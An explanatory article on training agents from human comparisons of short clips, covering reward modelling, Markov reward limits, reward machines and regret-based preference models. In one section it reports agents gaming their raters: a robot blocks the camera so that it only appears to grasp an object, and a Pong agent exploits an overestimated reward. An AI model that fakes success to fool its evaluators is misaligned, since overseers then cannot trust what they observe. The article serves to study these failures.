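# Judging long-run behavior from comparisons of short clips

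## How comparisons of short clips train an agent

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI agent from people's judgments of its behavior. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. From hundreds or thousands of these choices, a learning program estimates what people want to see, and the agent practices until it does well by that estimate. The method suits tasks that people can recognize when they see them but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

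*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method works with deep neural networks. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. An agent that manages a supply chain or runs a company acts over months or years, and its most important results may come long after a clip ends. Whether comparisons of such short clips can guide behavior over that time depends on how training turns them into a goal for the agent.

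### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behavior brings the most reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains the vocabulary with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent is the program that plays. At each time step it receives the state, here the current screen image or the last few images, and chooses an action for the figure it controls. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number, here the points scored. The agent chooses according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from the start of a task to its end.

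The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Most algorithms weight later rewards down by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would usually do in that state. An action that earns no immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to a high-value state.

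The discount factor γ also sets the agent's horizon, or how far into the future consequences count. A common rule of thumb is that the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Christiano and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for Atari video games and 0.995 for simulated robots, which gives 100 and 200 steps. Their Atari agents took about 15 steps per second, so 100 steps lasted under seven seconds, roughly four times the length of a clip. A reward one minute away counted about one ten-thousandth as much as an immediate one. An effective horizon of 30 days at the same pace would require a γ of about 0.99999997.

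### The training loop

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes its rewards from the environment. Christiano and colleagues replaced that signal with a reward model, a neural network that gives each step a number. The training program adjusts the network until its numbers predict people's choices. The system is a loop of three processes that run at the same time.

In one process, the agent follows its current policy to produce trajectories, the reward model assigns a reward to each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total reward. Both networks start untrained, so the earliest clips show random movement. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of all comparisons came from this early stage.

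Meanwhile, the program cuts clips out of the trajectories and sends them in pairs to a rater. The two clips almost never begin in the same state, so a rater may have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one that has already fallen over. The rater can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", which makes the program discard the pair. To choose the pairs, the program trains three reward models on different samples of the rater's answers, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and sends the rater those on which the three models disagree most. This is a crude way to find informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

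The remaining process refits the reward model to the raters' answers and passes the new version back to the agent. As the policy improves, the clips begin to show behavior that no rater has seen, and new answers correct the reward model's estimates for that behavior. Without those corrections, the method can fail badly. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on without end. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that this happens because the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has rated. It can estimate them too high, and the agent then learns to seek those situations out.

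### From a choice to a reward

A rater supplies only a choice, while the agent needs a number at every step. A preference model connects the two. It is an assumed formula for the chance that a rater picks one clip over another, given some measure of how good each clip is. In the 2017 work that measure is the partial return, the sum of the reward model's numbers over the steps of one clip. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the partial returns of two clips, the formula is:

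P(rater picks clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess uses a similar method to estimate one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their Elo ratings. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))), the S-shaped logistic curve, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50 percent when the sums are equal and approaches 100 percent as clip 1's sum increases relative to clip 2's.

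Suppose the reward model's numbers add up to 1.5 for one clip and 0.3 for the other. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.3) is about 1.35. The predicted chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring clip is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.35), or about 77 percent.

The training program compares such predictions with what raters actually chose. For each pair it computes the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

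where P₁ and P₂ are the predicted chances for the two clips, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the rater picked clip 1, 0 and 1 for clip 2, and one half each for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.26 if the rater picks the clip that the model favored and 1.46 if the rater picks the other. The program adjusts the reward model to make the total over all recorded pairs as small as possible, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than a hesitant one.

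Raters also make mistakes even when one clip is far better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This assumption lowers the 77 percent above to 74 percent and keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 percent.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. With clips of equal length, adding 5 to the reward of every step would not change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the fitting as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

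The formula also contains two assumptions about time. The first is that rewards within a clip are not discounted, so a good moment counts the same at the beginning or the end. Christiano and colleagues note that a discounted version would have been just as reasonable. The second, which later researchers dispute, is that a rater's choice reflects the partial return rather than where each clip seems to be heading.

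A single comparison does not show which steps made the preferred clip better. An Atari clip had 25 steps, and the rater's choice applies to the whole clip. The reward model can distinguish between steps only because the program fits it to many overlapping comparisons, in which some events appear repeatedly in the clips that raters prefer.

### What the 2017 experiments achieved

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues took tasks with a known reward, hid that reward from the agent, and used it only to measure the agent's final performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons by a human rater brought the agent close to the level it reached when trained on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the human with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient,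 except on a walking task called Ant, where they were clearly better. The raters for Ant had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model assigns positive reward to behavior that usually comes before high reward, so the agent is rewarded earlier. If so, a reward model trained on short clips can learn some signs of what will happen later, at least where the same sequence recurs often enough.

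Results on seven Atari games were mixed after 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score, because raters gave credit for any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's article on the same experiments, reports that the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. It also reports that a reward function written by hand in two hours produced a less elegant backflip.

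The short clips were meant to save human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories, which took about ten times as much human time per comparison, according to the conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues. With clips, people had to look at less than 1 percent of what the agent did. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

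These results are for goals that people can judge from a short clip. Following their guide, raters of the robotics tasks mostly judged whether the robot was moving to the right, how high its center was, or whether a pendulum pointed up, all of which they could see in a second and a half. The original rewards for these tasks also penalized large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque, so the near-match with the true reward holds for a version of the tasks without it. The evidence from real people is also thin in places, since each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the rating on two of the robotics tasks.

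### From seconds to months

The core of the method has hardly changed since. *PrefO2O* (2026) still sums a learned reward over each clip and fits that reward with the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies the same loop to a simulated robot arm but replaces the rater with an AI judge that compares scenes from the arm's attempts and selects the better one.

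Developers of language models adopted the formula but changed what people compare. Their raters read two complete answers to the same prompt, and the reward model assigns one score to each combination of prompt and answer. The rater sees more than a clip would show, but still doesn't see what happened afterward. Someone rating a piece of advice, for example, doesn't know whether the user followed it or how things turned out.

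When an agent acts over months, much of what matters will happen outside the clip. In their 2017 instructions, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to decide based only on events "you actually witness in the clip" and, for the Atari games, not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, the contractors could treat its play as average. Rules like these probably make answers more consistent, but raters who follow them must leave out whatever they might have guessed about the future.

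Even when a clip shows an outcome, the action that caused it may have come much earlier. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that must not run out of air. A rater who sees the air run out will judge the clip worse, although the mistake was staying underwater some time before. The reinforcement learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions caused a later outcome, a problem called credit assignment. The discount factor limits how far back the algorithm can assign blame.

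Raters can also reward behavior that only looks good at first. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. A clearer picture would not help raters judge a decision that raises sales this quarter but drives customers away next year, because they would be rating it before the damage happened.

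Judging long-run behavior from short clips would be hardest for brain-like AGI, which *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) describes as a hypothetical general AI built on the brain's principles of learning, with a reward function in the role of innate drives. It would keep learning from reward throughout its existence, with no separate training phase. Its projects could last for years, such as founding and building up a company, the example in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. A rater's verdict on a short clip would cover a few seconds of that work and start to shape the agent long before anyone knew how the project would end.

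## When judging the parts is enough to judge the whole

A rater can teach an agent to avoid a consequence without foreseeing it. In the earlier example, a rater may well approve of the decision that raises sales now but drives customers away later. A year later, a clip shows the customers leaving, and a rater picks the other clip of the pair. The reward model then assigns a low reward to losing customers, and the agent's value estimates carry that low reward back to the decision.

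This is the strongest case for short clips, and ordinary reinforcement learning supports it. In chess, the usual reward is zero at every move until the last, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward depends only on the current board. DeepMind's program AlphaZero still learned from this reward to give up pieces for advantages that appeared many moves later. Its foresight came from its value estimates and its search through possible moves. Human drives may work similarly, since a burn hurts when it happens and people still learn to plan ahead to avoid hot stoves.

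Short clips also show more precisely which steps were good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that comparing whole trajectories can make it hard to tell which steps led to the rater's judgment, a problem that shorter clips resolve. However, many short clips contain nothing to judge. Two clips from the middle of a chess game would both have a partial return of zero, so a rater who judged only what happened in them would call a tie. In Atari games with rare rewards, the program that Christiano and colleagues used in place of raters often gave such ties, though they never made up a large majority of its answers.

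All this assumes that a rater can recognize a bad outcome from the clip alone, whatever happened before it.

### The assumption in exact form

Write s for the state and a for the action at each step. The assumption is that some fixed function r gives the worth of a whole trajectory as a sum:

worth = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

A trajectory's worth is a sum with one term per step, and a discount factor may weight the later terms. A trajectory of 600 steps is therefore worth exactly as much as the 24 clips of 25 steps that make it up. Each term depends only on the current state and action, which researchers call the Markov property, so a clip is worth the same whatever came before it. Different raters can then judge the clips in any order, without knowing where they came from.

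*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on this, though it also trains on the rater's reasons. Real raters may also consider what they expect to happen after the clip, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) and *SP3O* (2026) both use formulas that include this expectation.

Which preferences can a sum of this kind represent? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer with five axioms. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Four of the axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

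- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these four conditions have a utility function u that assigns a number to each complete history. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. But that reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past, which a short clip does not provide.

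The fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, removes the need for that memory. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B, and write t·A for step t followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step t. Putting the same step in front of two continuations may narrow the gap between them, but it can never reverse their order. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A). The term u(t) depends on one step only, so it can serve as that step's reward, and applying the equation again to A produces the familiar discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind exists if and only if all five axioms hold. With γ(t) = 1 everywhere, the result is the plain sum in the formula for clips.

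A practical test is whether anything in the past reverses the ranking of two actions the agent could take now. If it does, no reward that depends only on the present can be right.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that rewards for individual steps cannot express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. A step north is right after other steps north and wrong after steps east, but it gets the same reward in both cases because the position and the step are the same. Another task has two states with two actions in each, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states, and actions 1 and 2 contribute x₁ and x₂ in one state and y₁ and y₂ in the other. The good policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the bad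 ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the good policies cannot both earn more than the bad ones.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. These results do not show how often human goals lack a matching reward, because the sets were random and did not represent goals that anyone has.

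Some goals fail for another reason. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest profit that keeps the expected number of accidents below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate independence and continuity. When they do, no utility function over histories represents the goal, so even a reward that depends on the whole history would not help.

### The same clip with a different past

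Everyday tasks often can't be judged from their parts alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) argues that such tasks are more the norm than the exception in practice.

A promise has the same structure. Suppose that an agent may or may not have promised a customer a delivery on Friday, and that the four possible outcomes have these values:

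| | Agent delivers on Friday | Agent does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent promised | 2 | −5 |
| Agent did not promise | −1 | 0 |

Delivering is better by 7 after a promise but worse by 1 without one, because nobody wanted the goods. If Friday looks the same in both cases, a reward that depends only on Friday's state and action must give the same difference in both, so it can't match both. If the reward model outputs the average and one Friday in ten follows a promise, delivering scores −0.7 and not delivering scores −0.5. An agent that learned from those scores would break every promise it made. As long as the reward model's input covered only Friday, this would happen even if every rater knew about the promises and judged correctly.

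Adding up the scores of separate clips can account for stolen money, even though a clip of $10,000 arriving in an account looks the same whether the agent earned or stole it. The theft is also an event, so if a rater sees it and the reward model learns a large enough penalty, the total will be right. For example, the theft might score −50 and the money +10. The past causes a problem only when it changes what the agent should do next. It does in this case, because the agent should return the $10,000 if it stole it, but returning it after an honest sale would be a waste.

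Even the easy part depends on the penalty being the right size, and comparisons show order better than size. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a gamble. A safe action earns 0. A risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. A rater who adds up rewards and never makes a mistake will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. The reward model has to learn sizes from how often raters choose the worse clip, which works only if their error rate depends on how close the two clips are.

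Knox and colleagues also found that the scores' lack of a natural zero causes trouble in tasks that can end early, because adding the same amount to every step's reward can reverse the goal. If each step on the way to a destination has a reward of −1, the agent hurries. If the fitted reward is more than 1 higher, each step has a positive reward and the agent never arrives. So additivity alone does not guarantee that comparisons recover the right behavior.

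Whether a repeated loss causes trouble depends on what the state includes. Suppose that a company with $1 million loses $100,000 ten times. The tenth loss bankrupts it, but a clip of that loss may look just like a clip of the first. If the state includes the bank balance, the difference is visible and adding up the clips' values still works. But if what matters is how many times the same customer has put up with the same mistake, the state may not include that number. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent wants a total that varies little. Chance first gives it 0 or 1, and then it chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it cares enough about reducing the variation, it should choose the opposite of what it got, which requires remembering the first number.

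In all of these cases, the relevant events can appear in clips, but no single clip contains enough of them. A consequence that never appears in any clip is a different problem. A chemical may leak into groundwater where there is no camera, the damage may come after the recording stops, or a disaster that happens once a year may fall outside the small share of behavior that raters see. Better memory does not help with these cases, which need more sensors, longer records or a better choice of clips. A theft can belong to either group, depending on whether anything recorded it.

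### Adding a memory to the state

Chess itself requires a little memory of earlier moves. A photograph of the board does not show whether the king has moved, which would rule out castling, or how many times the position has occurred, which matters because a player can claim a draw on the third occurrence. Chess programs store such facts with the position and need no other record of the game.

The same fix works for other tasks. A reward machine is a chart of the stages of a task, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. For the coffee robot, the stages could be "no request" and "request open". A request moves the machine to "request open", and a delivery during that stage earns a reward and moves it back. A delivery during "no request" earns nothing. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that adding the machine's current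 stage to the state restores the reward's Markov property, so standard learning algorithms work.

For decisions over a limited number of periods, Haskell (2026) shows in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* exactly how much of the past the memory must keep. Two pasts can share one memory if they lead to the same present state, if every plan from there on is equally good after either, and if this remains true after any further step that both share. For the delivery agent, two pasts with the same open promises could count as one, provided that nothing else about them mattered. Haskell proves that merging pasts in this way gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation. This memory can be far smaller than the full history, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

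Someone or something also has to supply the memory. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) represents the task as an automaton, a chart of stages like the one for coffee, and has a program use it to compare trajectories. One version of the program ranks trajectories first by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order, then by how close it came to the next one. A reward model learns from these rankings, with the automaton's current stage added to the state. This removes the need for human raters, but only for tasks whose rules someone can write down in advance. A list of every kind of promise a company might make would be much harder to write than the rule for coffee.

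Other researchers try to learn the reward machine from data. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn it from states and information about the policy, without rewards or event labels, and demonstrate the method in small grid worlds. According to *FORM* (2025), learning a reward machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of stages and events grows.

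Human raters need the memory as well. Suppose the reward model's input records whether a promise is still open, but the rater sees only the Friday clip. The rater will judge Fridays with and without an open promise alike, so the model can't learn to score them differently. The rating screen would have to show the relevant past next to each clip, and raters would have to read it and understand how it bears on what they see. That past is one line of text for a coffee robot, but it could be a long file for an agent that has run a company for two years, and somebody would have to decide what goes into it.

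### Reward models that read the sequence

A reward model can also learn what to remember. In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues suggested using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, to compute rewards that depend on the whole sequence of observations. Their own reward model for Atari used only the last four observations.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built such a model in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. It keeps a hidden state h, a short list of numbers that it updates at every step, and bases each reward on the state, the action and h. The total is still the sum of the rewards, but each reward can now depend on the past.

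The researchers tested models on tasks where the agent's position alone does not determine the reward. In the Key task, a treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key elsewhere. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each step there afterward. The training data consisted of trajectories labeled with their total reward. On Key, the mean squared error in predicting that total was 7.8 for a model without memory and 0.4 for the memory model that did best overall. On almost every measure, at least 30 percent of the labels had to be swapped before that memory model did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

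The agent needed the memory too, so Early and colleagues added h to the state it observed. Agents that received the true reward but no information about the past performed poorly, because the right place to go depended on whether they had the key, which they could not observe.

These experiments require much more from a rater than comparing two clips does. The model learned from a numerical score for each whole trajectory, which ran for up to 100 steps in the simpler tasks and 500 in a spacecraft landing task. Programs supplied all the scores, and Early and colleagues leave tests with human raters to future work. They acknowledge that people find pairwise comparisons easier. They also limit the method to hidden information that affects the rating but not what happens next in the environment. For example, the method covers a broken promise that only makes a record worse, but not one that makes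 the customer cancel the next order.

A model that reads the sequence may also learn the rater's biases. People who look back on an experience tend to give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end. A hidden state can represent that bias as easily as a promise that has yet to be kept, and the ratings alone may not show which the model has learned. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should satisfy such a bias or correct for it.

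*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) returned to comparisons of clips and used real human choices, made by the researchers themselves. Its model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to assign each step a reward r that depends on the clip up to that point and a weight w that depends on the whole clip. The sum of w × r over the steps replaces the partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weights let a single moment, such as a robot flipping over, decide the comparison. When the agent trains, however, it receives only r at each step.

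The largest gain came in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert 100, agents averaged 49 with the new model, 20 with a memoryless reward model and 59 with the true reward. When a program that simply added up the true rewards made the choices instead of people, the new model averaged 50 and the memoryless one 26. The advantage was nearly as large even though these choices didn't depend on history, so much of it probably comes from a reward that is easier to learn from, as Kim and colleagues suggest, rather than from capturing history dependence in human judgments.

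Two walking and hopping robots give somewhat better evidence. With the program's choices, the new model and the memoryless one both averaged about 80. With human choices, the new model averaged 84 and the memoryless one 62, but most of that gap comes from one set of hopping data, on which the memoryless model's results varied widely between runs. The clearest case is a double backflip, which the hopping robot learned from 300 human comparisons. An agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn it, because the reward has to track how many times the robot has turned in the air, which a single frame does not show.

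A rater can judge a backflip from a short clip because the whole movement fits inside it. Kim and colleagues used clips of 100 steps, or three seconds, and during the agent's training their reward model used only the most recent 100 steps. For behavior that fits within that span, the rater still only has to watch two clips and pick one. But if an agent's behavior on Friday should depend on a promise it made last week, the rater would need to see both days in one clip, or a summary of the earlier day, and the reward model would need the same information.

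## What a choice between two clips says about the time after they end

So far, we have treated a clip's value as the sum of what happens in it. But a rater who watches a car speed toward a brick wall will probably think about the crash too, even if the clip ends a moment before it. The rater's choice then depends partly on what would happen after the clip, so interpreting it with the standard formula during training will lead to the wrong conclusion.

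### Three formulas for the same choice

Knox and colleagues use the car to compare two preference models. In one clip, the car starts out safe and ends just short of the wall, going too fast to stop. In the other, the car is in danger of crashing from the start but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash loses 10 points and a scrape loses 1. The first clip's partial return is 0, because the car hasn't hit anything yet, and the second's is −1. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 73 percent chance that a rater picks the car that is about to crash.

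The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is regret. Let R be the clip's partial return and V the value of a state under the best possible policy. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

V(start) is the best result that anyone could have achieved from the clip's first state. The sum in brackets is the best total still possible after what the agent did. Regret is the difference between them, or how much the agent's actions threw away. It is 0 if every action in the clip was the best available and positive otherwise. The preference model is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of partial return:

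P(rater picks clip 1) = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

The car heading for the wall began in a state worth 0 and ended in one worth −10, so its regret is 10. The escaping car began in a state worth −1, because the best possible outcome from there was a scrape. It got that outcome, so its regret is 0. The formula now gives a chance of more than 99.99 percent that the rater picks the escape.

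Regret can also distinguish between clips that have the same partial return. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes on the way to a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the standard formula treats them as equally good. But the steps toward the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Similarly, a rater who can tell which side's position is improving can choose between two clips from the middle of a chess game, before anyone has won or lost.

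The formula above needs a correction when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a $2 lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, so that buying it loses $1 on average. For a winning ticket, the formula gives a regret of −998, as if buying it had been better than the best decision. Knox and colleagues therefore average over luck at each step, so that regret measures the quality of the decision rather than how it turned out. Buying a ticket then has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses.

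The third preference model comes from *SP3O* (August 2026), which proposes a method for training a policy on comparisons of clips without a reward model. For a clip of four steps, the score that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is

score = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ F

where F is the rater's forecast of the return from the fourth action onward. The forecast assumes that the agent continues with the policy that produced the clip, whether or not that policy is any good. It may also be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction.

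The forecast model and regret give the same preference between the two cars. Their preferences can differ when one clip starts from a worse position than the other, because the forecast model has no term for the starting state. The difference shows in a third clip, in which a driver on an empty road carelessly scratches the car and loses half a point. The table assumes that γ is 1 and that the rater expects the first car to crash and the other two drivers to have no further trouble.

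| Clip | Partial return | Forecast score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Scratches the car on an empty road | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The careless driver ranks higher than the driver who escaped under partial return and the forecast model, but lower under regret. A rater who follows the forecast model gives an agent credit for starting in an easy situation.

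### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to find out which formula describes people better. The raters first learned a game in which a van drives across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. After practicing the game, each rater compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

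The researchers dropped 58 of the 143 people because of their answers to questions about the game, and another 35 because they had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. Everyone had learned the same rewards, so the researchers could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and compare the choices these predicted with the choices people made. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.573 for regret, 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the rater's actual answer a probability of about 56 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return and 50 percent for guessing, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

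A more flexible formula gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. Partial return alone corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The weights that best fitted people's choices, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.548. People therefore gave where the van ended up nearly as much weight as what it earned on the way. They adjusted for the starting state about half as much as the regret model does, which puts them between regret and a forecast that ignores the start.

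The test favored regret in some ways. The raters knew the rewards exactly, the consequences were only a few moves away, and the researchers chose many pairs because the two formulas disagree on them. However, they had designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would often struggle to find the best route, which makes regret harder to judge.

The choice of formula affected the final behavior less. When the researchers divided the preferences into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

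### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Results from small data sets can be due to chance, so Knox and colleagues also asked what would happen with unlimited data. Suppose a program has answers about every possible pair of clips of a given length, from raters who follow one of the formulas exactly. A preference model is identifiable if the reward function that best fits those answers always has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

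The regret model passes this test. A reward function that reproduces all the answers must rank the clips in the same order as the true reward function. Regret is never below 0 and equals 0 only when every action in a clip is optimal, so the top-ranked clips are exactly those with only optimal actions. Since the data cover every possible clip, these top clips include every optimal action in every state. An optimal policy is one that uses only these actions, so both reward functions have the same optimal policies. The proof depends only on the order of the clips, so it holds even if raters make mistakes, as long as they pick the clip with less regret more than half the time.

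Partial return can fail the test, as it does in the gamble from the previous section. A rater who compares outcomes gives the same answers whether the win is 9 or 11. A rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action to the safe one in the first step if the win is 11, even in a clip where the risky action loses, and prefers the safe one if the win is 9.

Another counterexample involves no chance. An agent can end a task immediately by failing, for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, but worse if each step has a penalty of 6, for a total of 12. In both cases, a rater who compares one-step clips and makes no mistakes prefers any step of the detour to the failure. Because the answers are identical, we can't tell from them which route the agent should take.

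Longer clips do not remove the problem, because the detour can always be one step longer than the clip. Suppose clips last 25 steps, the detour takes 26 steps, and the penalty for failure is 255 points. If the agent loses 9 points per step on the detour, it loses 234 in total and should take the detour. If it loses 10 points per step, it loses 260 in total and should fail instead. But 25 steps of the detour lose at most 250 points, so in both cases the rater prefers every clip without the failure to every clip with it. For any fixed clip length, there is some task in which partial returns are not enough to identify the best policy.

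These counterexamples assume that raters never make mistakes. If raters' mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, those mistakes would reveal the missing sizes, but Knox and colleagues call it undesirable to rely on such a precise pattern of error. In one of their tests, a program made mistakes in exactly this pattern on ten small grids, where a risky square gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability. With 3,000 comparisons per grid, partial return still failed to produce near-optimal behavior in any grid, while the regret model produced it in all ten.

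Partial return has two more weaknesses, even if raters make mistakes in the assumed way. One is the added constant, which can reverse the goal of a task that can end early. The other is that comparisons of one-step clips contain no information about how much the rater cares about the future, because the discount factor γ affects only later steps. The regret model avoids both problems because changing the constant or γ in a way that changes the best action also changes which clips have the least regret.

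### When the algorithm mistakes advantage for reward

Most training programs still use partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what these programs learn if raters actually judge by regret. Regret is also a sum over steps. Each step contributes the action's advantage, measured against the best policy, with the sign reversed. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. A program that fits one number per step to such judgments will therefore learn advantages, which it then passes to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if they were rewards.

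If the advantages are exact, the agent still learns the right behavior. No reward is above 0, so no return can be above 0. An agent that always chooses the best action gets a reward of 0 at every step, so every state has the maximum value of 0 under the best policy. The return from taking an action and then following that policy is the action's advantage plus γ times 0, or just its advantage. The action with the highest return is therefore the one that was best under the true reward, whatever the value of γ.

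The agent also finds this behavior sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for consequences. In the car example, the true reward penalizes the driver when the car hits the wall, while the advantage does so as soon as a crash becomes unavoidable. In 100 grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with learned advantages as its reward than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial-return formula works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. The 2017 experiments with the driving game Enduro fit this explanation, since raters rewarded progress toward passing a car before the agent had passed it.

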